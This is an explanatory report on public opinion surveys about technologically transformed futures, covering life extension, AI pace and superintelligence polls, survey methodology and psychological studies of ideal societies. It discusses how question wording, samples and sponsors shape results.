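# What People Want from a Technologically Transformed Future: The Survey Evidence

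## What these surveys ask and how they are done

Public opinion research on the long-term future studies what people expect and want from technologies that do not exist yet or exist only in early forms, such as treatments that slow ageing, settlements on other planets, computers with experiences of their own, and AI more capable than any human. Polling firms, universities, AI companies and campaign groups conduct this research. Their methods range from a short online questionnaire to a weekend of briefing and discussion. Readers can compare the results only if they know who answered and exactly what they were asked and told.

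For *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), interviewers for Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, telephoned 2,012 adults in March and April 2013. They described medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120, and asked whether the respondent would personally want them. Of those surveyed, 38% said yes and 56% said no.

A "no" here could come from someone who finds 90 years enough, someone who distrusts new medicines, or someone who would love to be a healthy 120-year-old but pictures three extra decades in a nursing home. It could also be a cautious reply from someone who had never thought about the matter. Before the call, 54% had heard nothing of the idea, so some of the answers are probably nonattitudes, or opinions made up on the spot. Pew was deliberately vague about how the treatments would work and how healthy people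 would be at 120. David Masci, one of the researchers, said in HuffPost's *Radical Life Extension, Anti-Aging Prospects Draw Wary Response* that people have to understand the question, but a pollster who explains too much starts to steer the answer.

Earlier in the same interview, Pew had asked how long people would like to live. The median answer was 90. Only 9% named an age above 100, and another 9% gave no age. Even if everyone in those two groups later said yes to the treatments, that leaves about a fifth of the sample who named an age of 100 or less and then wanted treatments that would take the average person to 120. They could have answered both questions carefully, picturing ageing as it happens now for the first and slower ageing for the second.

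### Expecting, wanting and permitting

Pew asked about the same prospect in several other ways.

| Kind of answer | What Pew asked, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Will the average American live to at least 120 by 2050? | 25% definitely or probably |
| Want for oneself | Would you want the treatments? | 38% yes |
| Want for society | Would they be good or bad for society? | 41% good, 51% bad |
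| Permission | Should everyone who wants them be able to get them? | 79% agree |
| Guess about others | Would most people want them? | 68% yes |

The first four rows measure different things, which pollsters and journalists often treat as the same. A headline writer could use this one survey to report either that Americans reject radically longer lives or that four in five want them open to all. Since 51% called the treatments bad for society and 79% said everyone should be able to get them, at least 30% said both. By the same arithmetic, at least 35% would refuse the treatments themselves but leave them open to others. Those people distinguish between what they would choose for themselves and what they would stop others from choosing.

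The permission question is the weakest of the four because it also measures concern for fairness. Two thirds of the sample expected that only the wealthy would have access, and someone who would prefer no treatments at all might still agree that any that come should be available to the poor too. Asking whether the law should allow the treatments would have separated permission from fairness better.

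In the last row, 38% of respondents said they would want the treatments themselves, but 68% thought most people would. Either the 68% were wrong about other people, or the 38% understates how many would take the treatments if a doctor offered them. Researchers call an answer like the 38% a stated preference, meaning what people say they would choose rather than what they choose when the choice is real. Nobody can observe the real choice for treatments that do not exist.

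People's wishes and forecasts are also correlated. Pew Research Center found that 39% of those who wanted life-extending treatments expected people to be living to 120 by 2050, compared with 16% of those who did not want them. The survey cannot show whether wanting the treatments raised people's forecasts or the forecasts made the treatments more attractive.

Many surveys mix these kinds of question under one title. In 2014 Pew Research Center, working with *Smithsonian* magazine, asked whether humans would have long-term colonies on other planets within fifty years (an expectation), whether respondents would ride in a driverless car (a personal want), which futuristic invention they would most like to own (a wish, with no price given) and whether letting drones fly through most American airspace would be a change for the better (a judgement about both society and what should be allowed).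 Another common format asks whether a technology will have a more positive or more negative "impact" by a certain year, which combines a forecast with a value judgement. Someone who answers "negative" has said what they fear will happen, but not what they would like to happen instead.

Anyone who wants to use these answers needs to know how divided people's preferences are and what those preferences are evidence of. In the Pew survey, the same people split almost evenly on one question and agreed four to one on another. Their preferences might tell us something about which futures would be good, or only about which ones people will tolerate. Whatever they are evidence of, they might also matter because people have a right to a say in what happens to them.

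### The instruments

A national poll asks a sample of people, chosen to represent a whole country, the same questions, mostly with fixed answers. Such polls are the usual way to measure how common an opinion is and, if the sample is large enough, whether the young differ from the old. They reveal little about people's reasons, since respondents can only pick from the answers the pollster thought of. To reduce this problem in its 2013 survey, Pew ran two small telephone pilots in October 2011, asking 262 and 265 adults to say in their own words what came to mind when they thought of much longer lives. The researchers used the replies to write agree-or-disagree items on subjects such as overpopulation and inequality. They then ran a fuller pilot with 103 people and a pretest with 22.

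Vignette experiments are better at showing what causes people's answers. Researchers write several versions of a short scenario that differ in one detail, then randomly assign each participant one version to read. For example, half the participants might read about people who live to 120 in good health, while the other half read the same text without the words about health. If the first group is much keener on the idea, the words about health made the difference. Pew ran a similar two-question experiment in February 2013, with about 300 internet users in each group, to test whether mentioning the age of 120 mattered. It used a convenience sample, which is acceptable for that purpose because random assignment makes the two groups alike, but not for estimating how many Americans want to live to 120. A scenario also reflects its author's choices about the details that stay constant, and readers'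 reactions to a story may not predict their reactions to the real event.

Open-ended interviews are the best way to learn what respondents are picturing, because people bring up what matters to them and the interviewer can ask what they meant. They are a poor way to count how many people hold a view, because someone who never mentions freedom may care about it a great deal, and because every percentage depends on how the researchers sorted the replies into categories. Rainie and Anderson (2024) used a written version for *A New Age of Enlightenment?*. They directly invited 2,000 technology experts to say how AI will have changed life by 2040 and what people stand to gain and lose, and 166 people wrote an answer. Invitees could pass the link on, so the true response rate can't be calculated, and Rainie and Anderson describe the exercise as non-scientific. The answers show which arguments informed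 people make, but little about how common each one is.

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the first 14,866 responses to an online questionnaire that the physicist Max Tegmark set up to accompany his book *Life 3.0*. Respondents were self-selected, since anyone who found the questionnaire could fill it in. Tegmark asked about topics that ordinary polls seldom cover: whether people want superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks), who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and which of twelve future societies they prefer. The sample is more than seven times the size of Pew's, but it consists of people who came across a book about AI, or the website of an institute concerned about AI, and were interested enough to respond. The survey can therefore show which options such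 people find attractive, but not what the public wants.

Deliberative polls are designed to measure considered preferences, meaning what people want after they have learned and argued about a subject. Organisers survey a random sample, provide balanced briefing and moderated small-group discussion, and then survey the same people again. Because participants are by then better informed than the general public, their second answers do not measure current public opinion.

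Some companies have recently begun asking a language model what the public would say instead of surveying people, a practice known as "silicon sampling". Courtney Kennedy, who directs Pew Research Center's methods work, reports in the Center's *Q&A* that such estimates stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree. These flaws nearly rule out the method for measuring disagreement.

### Who answers

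In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew now recruits its panel by mailing invitations to randomly chosen home addresses, and nobody can volunteer. People can still ignore the letter, so some self-selection remains. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 9,750 people, 87% of the panel members invited, took part in a survey in May and June 2026. The cumulative response rate, which also accounts for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, was 3%. Weighting then brings the sample into line with the population on traits such as age and education, but it can't do the same for unmeasured traits, which could well include an interest in thinking about the far future.

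An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments, and whose answers the pollster weights afterwards. It is much cheaper than a probability panel. Pew Research Center (2023) compared the two on 28 benchmarks with known values and found an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Kennedy grants that the two may give similar results for the opinion of all adults on a single topic. Accuracy can't be checked in the same way for many of the questions in this report, because no government office records, for example, how many people want to live to 120.

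Opt-in panels also attract people who click through surveys for the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 opt-in respondents four questions to which the honest answer was almost certainly no. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one question. Removing those people improved the results, but a stricter check against voter records made them slightly worse because it also removed honest respondents who did not want to give their names. Bogus respondents tend to say yes to everything, and disproportionately claim to be under 30 or Hispanic. So when an opt-in poll finds that a small minority favours some exotic future, or that young people are especially enthusiastic about it, the result needs checking. AI makes the problem harder. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*,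 a talk to fellow pollsters, cites an estimate by Zhang and colleagues that bots accounted for between 6% and 19.6% of cases on most of the panels they assessed, and 41% on one.

A third kind of sample is made up of a product's users. An AI company that interviews its chatbot's users may reach enormous numbers of people in many countries and learn what they hope for, but it does not hear from people who tried the product and gave it up, or who object to it on principle. Opt-in panels have a similar gap. According to OPRE (2024), a brief from a US government research office, people without internet access have no chance of being in such a panel, and they are probably a small part of all those who would never join one. Weighting cannot correct for these missing groups, because the sample includes no one from them whose answers could be given more weight.

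### What a margin of error covers

Pew gave its 2013 survey a margin of error of plus or minus 2.9 points. The figure answers one narrow question: how far might the result be from what Pew would have found by putting the same questions, in the same way, to every adult in the country? For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gave some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

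1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at one half and *n* at 2,012, this comes to about 2.2 points. Pew's figure is higher because weighting counts some people more than others, which makes the sample about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140. Margins are much larger for small subgroups. For the 165 Hispanic Catholics in the survey, the margin was 9.4 points, so a ten-point gap between them and another small group may be due to chance.

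The margin-of-error formula does not account for question wording or self-selection. When one Pew survey asked about a long life in two ways, 9% named an age over 100 and 38% wanted treatments to reach 120, a gap ten times the margin of error. For Tegmark's 14,866 self-selected respondents, the formula gives a margin of 0.8 points, which would be meaningful only if they had been randomly selected. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, therefore restricts the margin to probability samples. Some opt-in pollsters instead publish a "credibility interval", which looks the same but rests on modelling assumptions that may be difficult to check. The guide adds that no poll has a measurable overall margin of error, because the error from a badly written question cannot be quantified.

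### Who pays

A survey's funder has a large say in which futures it covers, how the questions describe them, when the results appear and which number leads the press release. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Tegmark heads, published a call for a prohibition on superintelligence together with a national poll. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the poll as a survey of 2,000 American adults. A campaign group is unlikely to publicise a poll that undermines its campaign. An AI company has the opposite interest, and it also controls access to its own users. University centres have less money at stake, though they too want people to read their reports. Rainie and Anderson commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to survey 1,021 adults from a probability panel and printed every question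 with the share who were unsure, so readers can judge the wording.

A sponsored result can still be accurate. Readers can check it by reading the exact question and seeing whether a sponsor with different interests got a similar answer. Sponsors can be misled too. Langer recounts how the Bible Society, a British charity, commissioned surveys from the polling firm YouGov that seemed to show a rise in churchgoing among young adults. YouGov later found that it had not applied its anti-fraud measures properly and that some respondents were fraudulent. The society said that as a client it had no access to those systems and had relied on YouGov's assurances.

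## How people answer questions about futures they have never considered

In Pew Research Center's 2013 telephone survey on slower ageing, at least 48% of the sample took a side within seconds on an idea they had never heard of. AI is more familiar, but when Pew surveyed 11,201 Americans in the summer of 2023, 56% said they had heard a little about it and 10% said they had heard nothing at all.

How people use the few seconds they spend on a survey question affects what their answers can tell us. The best-known account is *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, by the political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992). It draws on work by psychologists who divide answering into four steps. People decide what the question is about, search their memory for relevant thoughts, combine those thoughts into a view, and match that view to one of the options. Any of these steps can change the answer.

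### Four steps from question to answer

People often understand a question differently from the person who wrote it. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They randomly gave each person the term "artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and asked, without defining it, which of ten products use it. In the "artificial intelligence" group, 64% ticked social robots and 63% ticked virtual assistants. Fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon, all of which rely on it. Some of this was carelessness, since only 68% of the "robotics" group ticked industrial robots. Still, a respondent who thinks AI includes robots but not search engines is giving an opinion on something much narrower than the pollster meant.

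People then search their memory for relevant thoughts, which Zaller and Feldman call "considerations", meaning reasons to favour one side over the other. People hold far more of these than they can recall at once, and which ones they recall depends partly on chance and partly on what they were just thinking about. In a Cold War experiment, interviewers asked half of a sample of Americans whether communist reporters should be allowed to work in the United States, and 37% said yes. They first asked the other half whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, and 73% of that group then agreed to let communist reporters in. The earlier question presumably made people think of fairness.

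Arguments given before a question about AI may affect answers in the same way. In April 2023, YouGov gave Americans an argument for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported the pause. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities gave arguments on both sides, and 51% supported a pause on AI research. Both results appear in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024. The two questions also differ in other ways, so the lack of a counterargument in YouGov's question may explain only part of the gap.

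In the third step, people average whatever has come to mind. Suppose 80% of a woman's considerations favour a technology and 20% count against it. If she answers with the first one she thinks of, her chance of giving the same answer on two occasions is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If she knows the subject well enough to recall three considerations and goes with the majority, her chance of favouring the technology is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%, and her chance of repeating her answer rises to about 81%. So two people with the same mix of beliefs can give quite different survey responses if one has thought about the subject more. People whose considerations divide evenly will repeat their answer only half the time, however many considerations they recall.

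Finally, people have to fit their judgment to the options, and many who have no view will pick a side unless the questionnaire lets them say so. Smith's (1981) review, *Nonattitudes*, cites experiments in which offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raised the share choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans, the share who didn't place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative rose from 4.7% to 22.4% when interviewers offered the option.

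Numerical answer options can also influence how people respond. Zhang and Dafoe asked people how likely each of fifteen global disasters was to happen within ten years and harm at least a tenth of humanity. Taken literally, the average answers imply that about eight of them will happen. One explanation they offer is that people chose answers near the middle of the scale, where the option was 40–60%.

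Something similar may have happened with human extinction. Two polls in 2023 asked Americans how likely AI is to cause it over roughly the next century. The median answer was 1% in one and 15% in the other, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). In the first poll, 1% was the third lowest of six options, so it too was near the middle of the list. AI Impacts argues that people's real estimate, if they have one, must be well below 15%, because they rate several other dangers as bigger. Neither figure seems reliable as the public's estimate of the risk.

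### Is there an opinion underneath?

The political scientist Philip Converse raised this doubt in 1964, using a panel of Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Smith reports that their answers correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5 from one interview to the next. The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 answers. If people had been changing their minds, the changes should have accumulated, making the 1960 answers harder to predict.

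Converse concluded that some respondents had fixed opinions and the rest had none. Those without opinions chose more or less at random each time, to be polite or to hide their ignorance, and he called their answers nonattitudes. If he was right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 belonged to the random group, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. The data matched this prediction almost perfectly on a question about power and housing, and came close on the others. At the extreme, researchers took such results to mean that up to 80% of people had no real position on an issue.

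George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, and his colleagues asked Americans about an invented law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975. Across a series of surveys on laws that were fictitious or unknown to the public, 20% to 40% of Americans offered an opinion, according to HuffPost. In one experiment, adding the option "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share who gave an opinion on the invented Act from 24% to 4%. *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of the British public also gave opinions on policy issues that did not exist.

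HuffPost and YouGov later repeated the question online with an "unsure" option, and 15% took a side. When they told respondents that President Obama wanted to repeal the Act, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When they attributed the idea to Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. Respondents had no opinion about the Act itself, so many relied on their opinion of Obama. Answers made up on the spot can therefore differ sharply between groups, so a clear split does not prove that people had thought about the subject.

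Questions about future technology are better than Bishop's in one respect, because they usually describe what they ask about. Someone who has never thought about living to 120 may still have firm beliefs about death, God or overcrowding, and can apply them at once. Smith pointed out that Converse's term "nonattitudes" blurs two kinds of answer. It covers answers from people who have no idea what the question refers to, and apparently also answers from people who understand it and sincerely form their first view as they respond. The second kind still tells us something about the person's values.

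Christopher Achen, one of Converse's critics, reanalysed the same panel in 1975 and argued that people have steady opinions, but vaguely worded questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman disagree with both Converse and Achen. They think most people have several real and conflicting reactions to an issue, but no fixed opinion that combines them.

In one study, interviewers asked 457 Americans in May 1987 and 360 in June about government job guarantees, public services and aid to Black Americans. They asked half of them, right after each answer, what had gone through their minds, and between 36% and 48% showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. They asked the other half to talk about the issue before answering, and about 75% showed some ambivalence. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government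 had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Neither answer was random, and the teacher showed no sign of noticing the conflict.

People whose remarks were more consistent were also less likely to switch sides. Among those who explained their answers on job guarantees afterwards, 91% of people whose remarks all favored one side took the same side in both months, compared with about 80% of people whose remarks were mixed but leaned one way. The groups were small, and coders disagreed on 10% to 15% of the remarks, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

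This account probably suits future technology better than Converse's does. Most people have plenty of beliefs that bear on genetic enhancement or intelligent machines, but no practice in weighing those beliefs against each other.

### Extra thought and extra facts

Zaller and Feldman did not find the steadier answers they had expected from people who stopped to think first. Among the less politically aware, the correlation between the May and June answers on job guarantees was 0.45 for those who talked the issue through before answering and 0.68 for those who simply answered. The comparison is imperfect because only the second group had a "no interest" option, which removed many people who would have answered carelessly. But in experiments that support the same conclusion, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that asking people to explain an attitude can make it a worse guide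 to what they later do, perhaps because people bring up the reasons they can put into words and neglect what they feel.

Giving people facts doesn't necessarily lead them to agree either. In 2009, Dan Kahan and colleagues published an experiment on nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, which most of their American participants knew little about. Among those who read a short, balanced account of its risks and benefits, the views of people with different cultural values moved apart. Those values seem to have shaped how they judged something new, much as party had shaped opinions of the made-up Act.

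Some people's answers hardly change when they read about the subject first. Before asking about AI and the American military, Zhang and Dafoe gave some respondents a short news article. An article on the dangers of an arms race with China slightly lowered support for more investment in military AI. A nationalist article and one that appealed to common humanity made no detectable difference.

These studies gave people only a moment to reflect or a page of text to read, which is much less preparation than a weekend of briefing and discussion.

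### How fast should AI go?

In one 2023 survey, 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI down, while in another, 49% said AI development was too fast. The 72% figure comes from *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, a press release from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that says it aims to both gauge and shape public opinion. Vox reported it as the share of American voters who wanted to slow AI down. The 49% figure comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation.

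| What differed | The 72% result | The 49% result | Could it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of question | What should happen | A judgement of the current pace | Partly: some people may find the pace tolerable and still prefer a slower one |
| Middle option | Two opposing statements | "Fine", which 30% chose | Yes, probably most of it |
| No side taken | 16% | 19% "uncertain" | Very little, since the shares are close |
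| Subject | Development and deployment | Development | A little, if people mind AI products more than research |
| Population | 1,001 voters | Adults | A little, in either direction |
| Date | 18–21 July 2023 | During 2023 | Only if opinion moved quickly |
| Other questions in the survey | Catastrophe, extinction, jobs, hacking | Extinction, bans, the welfare of AI systems | Possibly, depending on their order |
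| Sponsor | Campaigns for caution on AI | Studies attitudes to AI systems as possible minds | Only through the choices above |
| Chance | Margin of 3.3 points | Similar for a national sample | No, the gap is far too wide |

The case for the middle option rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose the two samples held the same views. In the AIMS survey 49% said too fast, 2.5% too slow, 30% fine and 19% uncertain. Take away "fine", leave the uncertain people roughly where they are, and the 30% have to go somewhere. If about 23 points go to "slow down" and most of the remainder to "speed up", the result is very close to the other poll, where the split was 72% to 12%. (The 12% is the figure that AI Impacts gives. The press release says 8%, which matches a different item in the same poll.)

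A third poll supports this. In March 2023, Public First asked Americans what should happen with AI development and included a middle option, which 39% chose: keeping the same pace. Another 33% wanted to slow development and 11% wanted to accelerate it. With the middle option available, support for slowing fell well below half, even though the question was about policy.

The surveys also suggest that different samples are not the main cause, because answers varied widely between questions within the same survey. Among the AI Policy Institute's voters, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately", 62% thought it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly, and 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced research. In the AIMS project, 49% called the pace too fast, but 71% supported public campaigns to slow AI down.

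The direction of opinion was the same under every wording. Among people who took a side, 95% in the AIMS survey thought AI was going too fast rather than too slow, while 86% in the AI Policy Institute's poll and 75% in Public First's preferred slower to faster. In 2023 it was reasonable to say that far more Americans wanted AI to slow down than to speed up, but only some wordings produced a majority for slowing down.

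### Signs of a real attitude

Defenders of surveys can cite results like the last one to argue that something steady must be producing the answers if they keep the same direction across wordings, repeated surveys and related questions. Much of this fits Zaller and Feldman's account, in which a person's answers vary around a stable average.

The strongest example for AI is the statement that it "requires careful management". Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied whether the statement mentioned AI, robots or both, and found no detectable difference in agreement, which was 82% overall. GovAI, the research centre behind that survey, reports that American agreement with the AI version rose from 83% in 2018 to 91% in 2023. The public does seem to hold this view, but almost any consideration about a powerful technology, hopeful or fearful, is a reason to manage it carefully, so people are likely to agree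 whichever one comes to mind. They also don't have to give anything up by agreeing. The statement passes the test partly because it leaves out everything people might disagree about.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported regulation to slow AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. The two figures add up to 108%, even without anyone who was undecided.

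In Converse's panel, moreover, the overall percentages barely moved between interviews even though large numbers of individuals switched sides, because the switches cancelled out. A poll that repeats its question each year with a new sample cannot detect such switching. This may not matter much for estimating how the country leans, but it matters a great deal for claiming that 72% of people hold a certain opinion.

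Five checks help to tell a settled attitude from an answer made up on the spot:

- Ask the same people again some weeks or months later. When interviewers did this in 1980 with questions on Russia and on public services, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, and chance alone would have produced about 30%.
- Offer a way out, such as "haven't thought about it", and a middle option where one makes sense. If most people take them, few had a view.
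- Give random halves of the sample opposite versions of the statement. Support in one half and opposition in the other should not add up to more than 100%.
- Compare answers that ought to be related. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even at the risk of an arms race, and whether it should cooperate with China even at the cost of some advantages. The answers had a correlation of −0.05. Some people may sincerely want both, but a public with a settled view of the trade-off would probably show a clearly negative figure.
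- Ask people what they were thinking of when they answered. If they pictured a different technology, or reacted to the politician in the question, the percentage is about something else.

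## What people picture when they imagine an ideal society

Most polls about the future ask people to judge one technology at a time. A few psychologists have instead asked people how good they would make their own lives if they could choose, and what the best possible society would be like. Their findings matter because many hopeful accounts of the future assume that people will always want more health, pleasure and years of life if nothing stands in the way.

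Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, use the term "maximization principle" for the assumption that people want as much of a good thing as they can get. Economists often rely on it to model how people spend and invest. Under the rival moderation principle, people limit how much of a good thing they want, even in a perfect world. Aristotle placed the ideal between too little and too much, and the same idea is found in Buddhism, Confucianism and Taoism.

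### How much people ask for

Hornsey and colleagues tested the two principles in two online surveys of people from a commercial panel. The first covered 2,392 people in nine countries and territories, and the second covered 27 countries and territories. The abstract gives a sample of 6,239 for the second survey, but the researchers analysed 5,650 after removing people who lived elsewhere or failed an attention check.

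Five questions were about the respondent's own life, such as "If you could choose your level of health, what level would you choose?" People answered on a scale from 0 to 100, with a label at each end.

| Quality | Label at 0 | Label at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Completely unhealthy | Completely healthy |
| Freedom | Absolutely no freedom | Absolute freedom |
| Happiness | Only sadness, no happiness ever | Only happiness, no sadness ever |
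| Pleasure | Absolutely no pleasure | Continuous pleasure |
| Self-esteem | Absolutely no self-esteem | 100% unshakeable self-esteem |

In most countries the average ideal fell between 70 and 80. More than a third of people in the first survey chose 100 for health, but fewer than one in ten chose it for happiness.

Nine more questions used the same scale to ask about the respondent's own country, covering friendliness, morality, equality of opportunity, ambition, crime, freedom, creativity, technology and national security. In the second survey, people in 25 of the 27 places asked for less on these questions than on those about themselves. In Chile, the averages were 62 for society and 75 for the self. Someone who wants as much as possible of each good could still answer below 100 because the goods conflict, so the lower answers may have little to do with moderation. Absolute freedom, for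 example, is hard to combine with a total absence of crime. The phrase "absolute ambition in all things" also will not sound good to everyone.

People wrote in a number for intelligence and lifespan. They chose an IQ after looking at a diagram that labelled 100 as average, 130 as above average and 160 as exceptionally gifted. The mean answer in the first survey was about 123, after the researchers capped the 0.3% of answers above 228 at 228. On the usual scale, an IQ of 123 is higher than that of about 93% of people, though the researchers read it as a modest request.

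The lifespan question had two versions, both with a note that people could write "Forever". When people had to assume normal ageing, the median answer was 90 years, the same as in Pew's 2013 telephone survey. When they could imagine a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose to 120, and 29% chose to live forever.

The medians for single countries are much less reliable. With the pill, Peru's median was 150 years in the first survey and 500 in the second, while China's fell from about 200 to 120. Probably many people wrote something near 100, many wrote "Forever" and few wrote anything in between, so a small change in the sample could move the median a long way.

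### Does the scale lower the answers?

Carelessness can't explain most of the result. If everyone wanted 100, careless answers could only lower the average. With a fifth of the sample answering at random, it would be 90, but about 80% of people would still have chosen 100, and far fewer did. Only the second survey had an attention check, which asked people to select 100. If anything, the check raised the averages, because it would have caught someone who clicked the middle of every scale but missed someone who clicked 100 every time.

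The labels are a bigger problem. To choose 100 for happiness, people had to ask for a life with no sadness ever, even at a friend's funeral. Being completely healthy has no such drawback, and people chose 100 for health far more often. Many of those who chose less than 100 for happiness may have been rejecting a life without sadness, while still wanting to be much happier than they are. Hornsey and colleagues did not vary the labels, so we can't tell how much they affected the answers. Nor did they compare people's ideals with ratings of their present lives. An average ideal of 78 would suggest that people want only slightly better lives if they rate their present ones at 75, but much better lives if they rate them at 50.

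The written answers are less open to these objections. The IQ diagram may have steered people because its labels stopped at 160, but the lifespan question explicitly offered "Forever" and about 70% of people still named a limit. This is the best evidence in the two surveys for the moderation principle, though it concerns a choice about one's own life and doesn't show why people chose the limits they did.

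### Ideals for oneself and for society

Hornsey and colleagues expected more moderate answers from what they call holistic cultures, those influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. They argue that people in these cultures tend to think that good and bad depend on each other, that every state is temporary, and that the self is part of a network of people. Someone who thinks this way has less reason to ask for endless happiness. They counted China, Hong Kong, India and Japan as holistic in the first survey and added Singapore and South Korea in the second.

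The prediction held in both surveys. On the five questions about their own lives, people in holistic cultures averaged 74 in one survey and 72 in the other, compared with 80 and 78 elsewhere. Culture accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variation between individuals, however. In both surveys, the median ideal lifespan with the pill was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 in the others.

One objection is that people in some Asian countries avoid the ends of any scale. Hornsey and colleagues reply that the difference also appeared in the written answers, and that people in Indonesia and the Philippines, two Asian countries they don't classify as holistic, had some of the highest ideals. The reply is more convincing for lifespan than for IQ, where the gap shrank from eight points in the first survey to three in the second. South Korea had the lowest average on the five scales, at 64, but the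 third highest ideal IQ, at 132, so either Koreans make an exception for intelligence or they use scales differently.

*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) used data on ideal life satisfaction in 61 countries and found that the wish for maximum happiness is typical of Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic societies. This fits the Hornsey surveys only partly, because the four highest averages in the second survey came from Mexico, Brazil, the Philippines and Indonesia. The mismatch may arise because Krys and colleagues studied only life satisfaction, while the Hornsey average also includes health, freedom and self-esteem.

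Hornsey and colleagues found no reliable difference between holistic and other cultures in their ideals for society, but this doesn't show that the two agree. In the second survey, they estimated the gap at 0.15 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.14, so the 95% range runs from about −0.1 to 0.4. That range includes 0.39, the gap they found on ideals for the self. They suggest that people may have found an ideal society harder to rate than an ideal life, which would make the answers noisier and hide a real difference.

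### Would people be kinder there?

A list of desired levels leaves out what it would be like to live in the society as a whole. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) examined people's images of what their society will or should be like decades ahead. In eight studies with 595 participants in total, people imagined how a single change, and everything that came with it, would shape society in 2050. In the earlier studies, the world had limited climate change, or governments had relaxed abortion laws or legalised marijuana. In the last five, one religious group or another had gained power.

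Participants then rated how that society would differ from today's in several ways:

- social problems such as crime and inequality
- development, including education and technology
- people's character, meaning their warmth, competence and morality
- people's values, such as attachment to tradition or concern for others

Bain and colleagues compared these ratings with what participants supported in the present, such as whether they would act on climate change or vote for a Muslim politician. People backed a change more when they thought it would go with a warmer and more moral population, which the researchers call benevolence. Benevolence was the only rating linked to support across topics after the researchers accounted for the others. Expecting better technology or less crime was not consistently linked to support.

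The ratings may result from people's opinions as much as cause them. Someone who already wants legal marijuana will probably imagine pleasant people in a country where it is legal. The studies were also small, averaging about 74 people each. With a sample that size, researchers can't distinguish a simple correlation from chance unless it exceeds roughly 0.23, so they could easily have missed weaker links with crime or technology.

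If benevolence does matter this much, technological futures start at a disadvantage. *More Than Idyll Speculation* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on a common belief, which psychologists call the folk theory of social change, that societies become more capable and technologically advanced but less warm and moral as they modernise. People who believe this could dislike a story about the future even if they expected all its technology to work perfectly, because they would expect the people in it to be colder.

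### The Green utopia and the Sci-Fi utopia

In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues (2020) compared two complete visions of the future. They ran two experiments, with 124 and 288 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They randomly assigned participants in both experiments to imagine one of two future cities or describe an ordinary day in their own lives.

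The Green city runs on clean energy. It has no pollution, protects habitats for plants and animals, and has "just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty". The researchers link it to sufficiency, the idea that people can be content with enough. The Sci-Fi city, the vision of abundance, has immense energy sources, and its computers and robots meet almost every need and desire. Everyone has access to wealth and lives "free of material limitations".

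The researchers wanted to know whether either vision would move people to act. They drew on the utopian theorist Ruth Levitas, who argued that imagined ideal societies can lead people to work for change, support criticism by exposing the faults of the present, and offer compensation, a pleasant escape that may leave everything as it is. The first experiment measured all three functions with statements such as "I feel a strong urge to do something about the current world".

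| Average answer | Green | Sci-Fi | Ordinary day | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for the society, first experiment | 5.0 | 4.5 | not asked | No |
| Liking for the society, second experiment | 5.5 | 4.3 | not asked | Yes |
| Desire to change society, first experiment | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.7 | No |
| Likelihood of environmental action, second experiment | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 | Green above both |
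| Commitment to improving the economy, second experiment | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.1 | No |
| Belief that ordinary people can help bring it about, second experiment | 5.1 | 4.4 | not asked | Yes |

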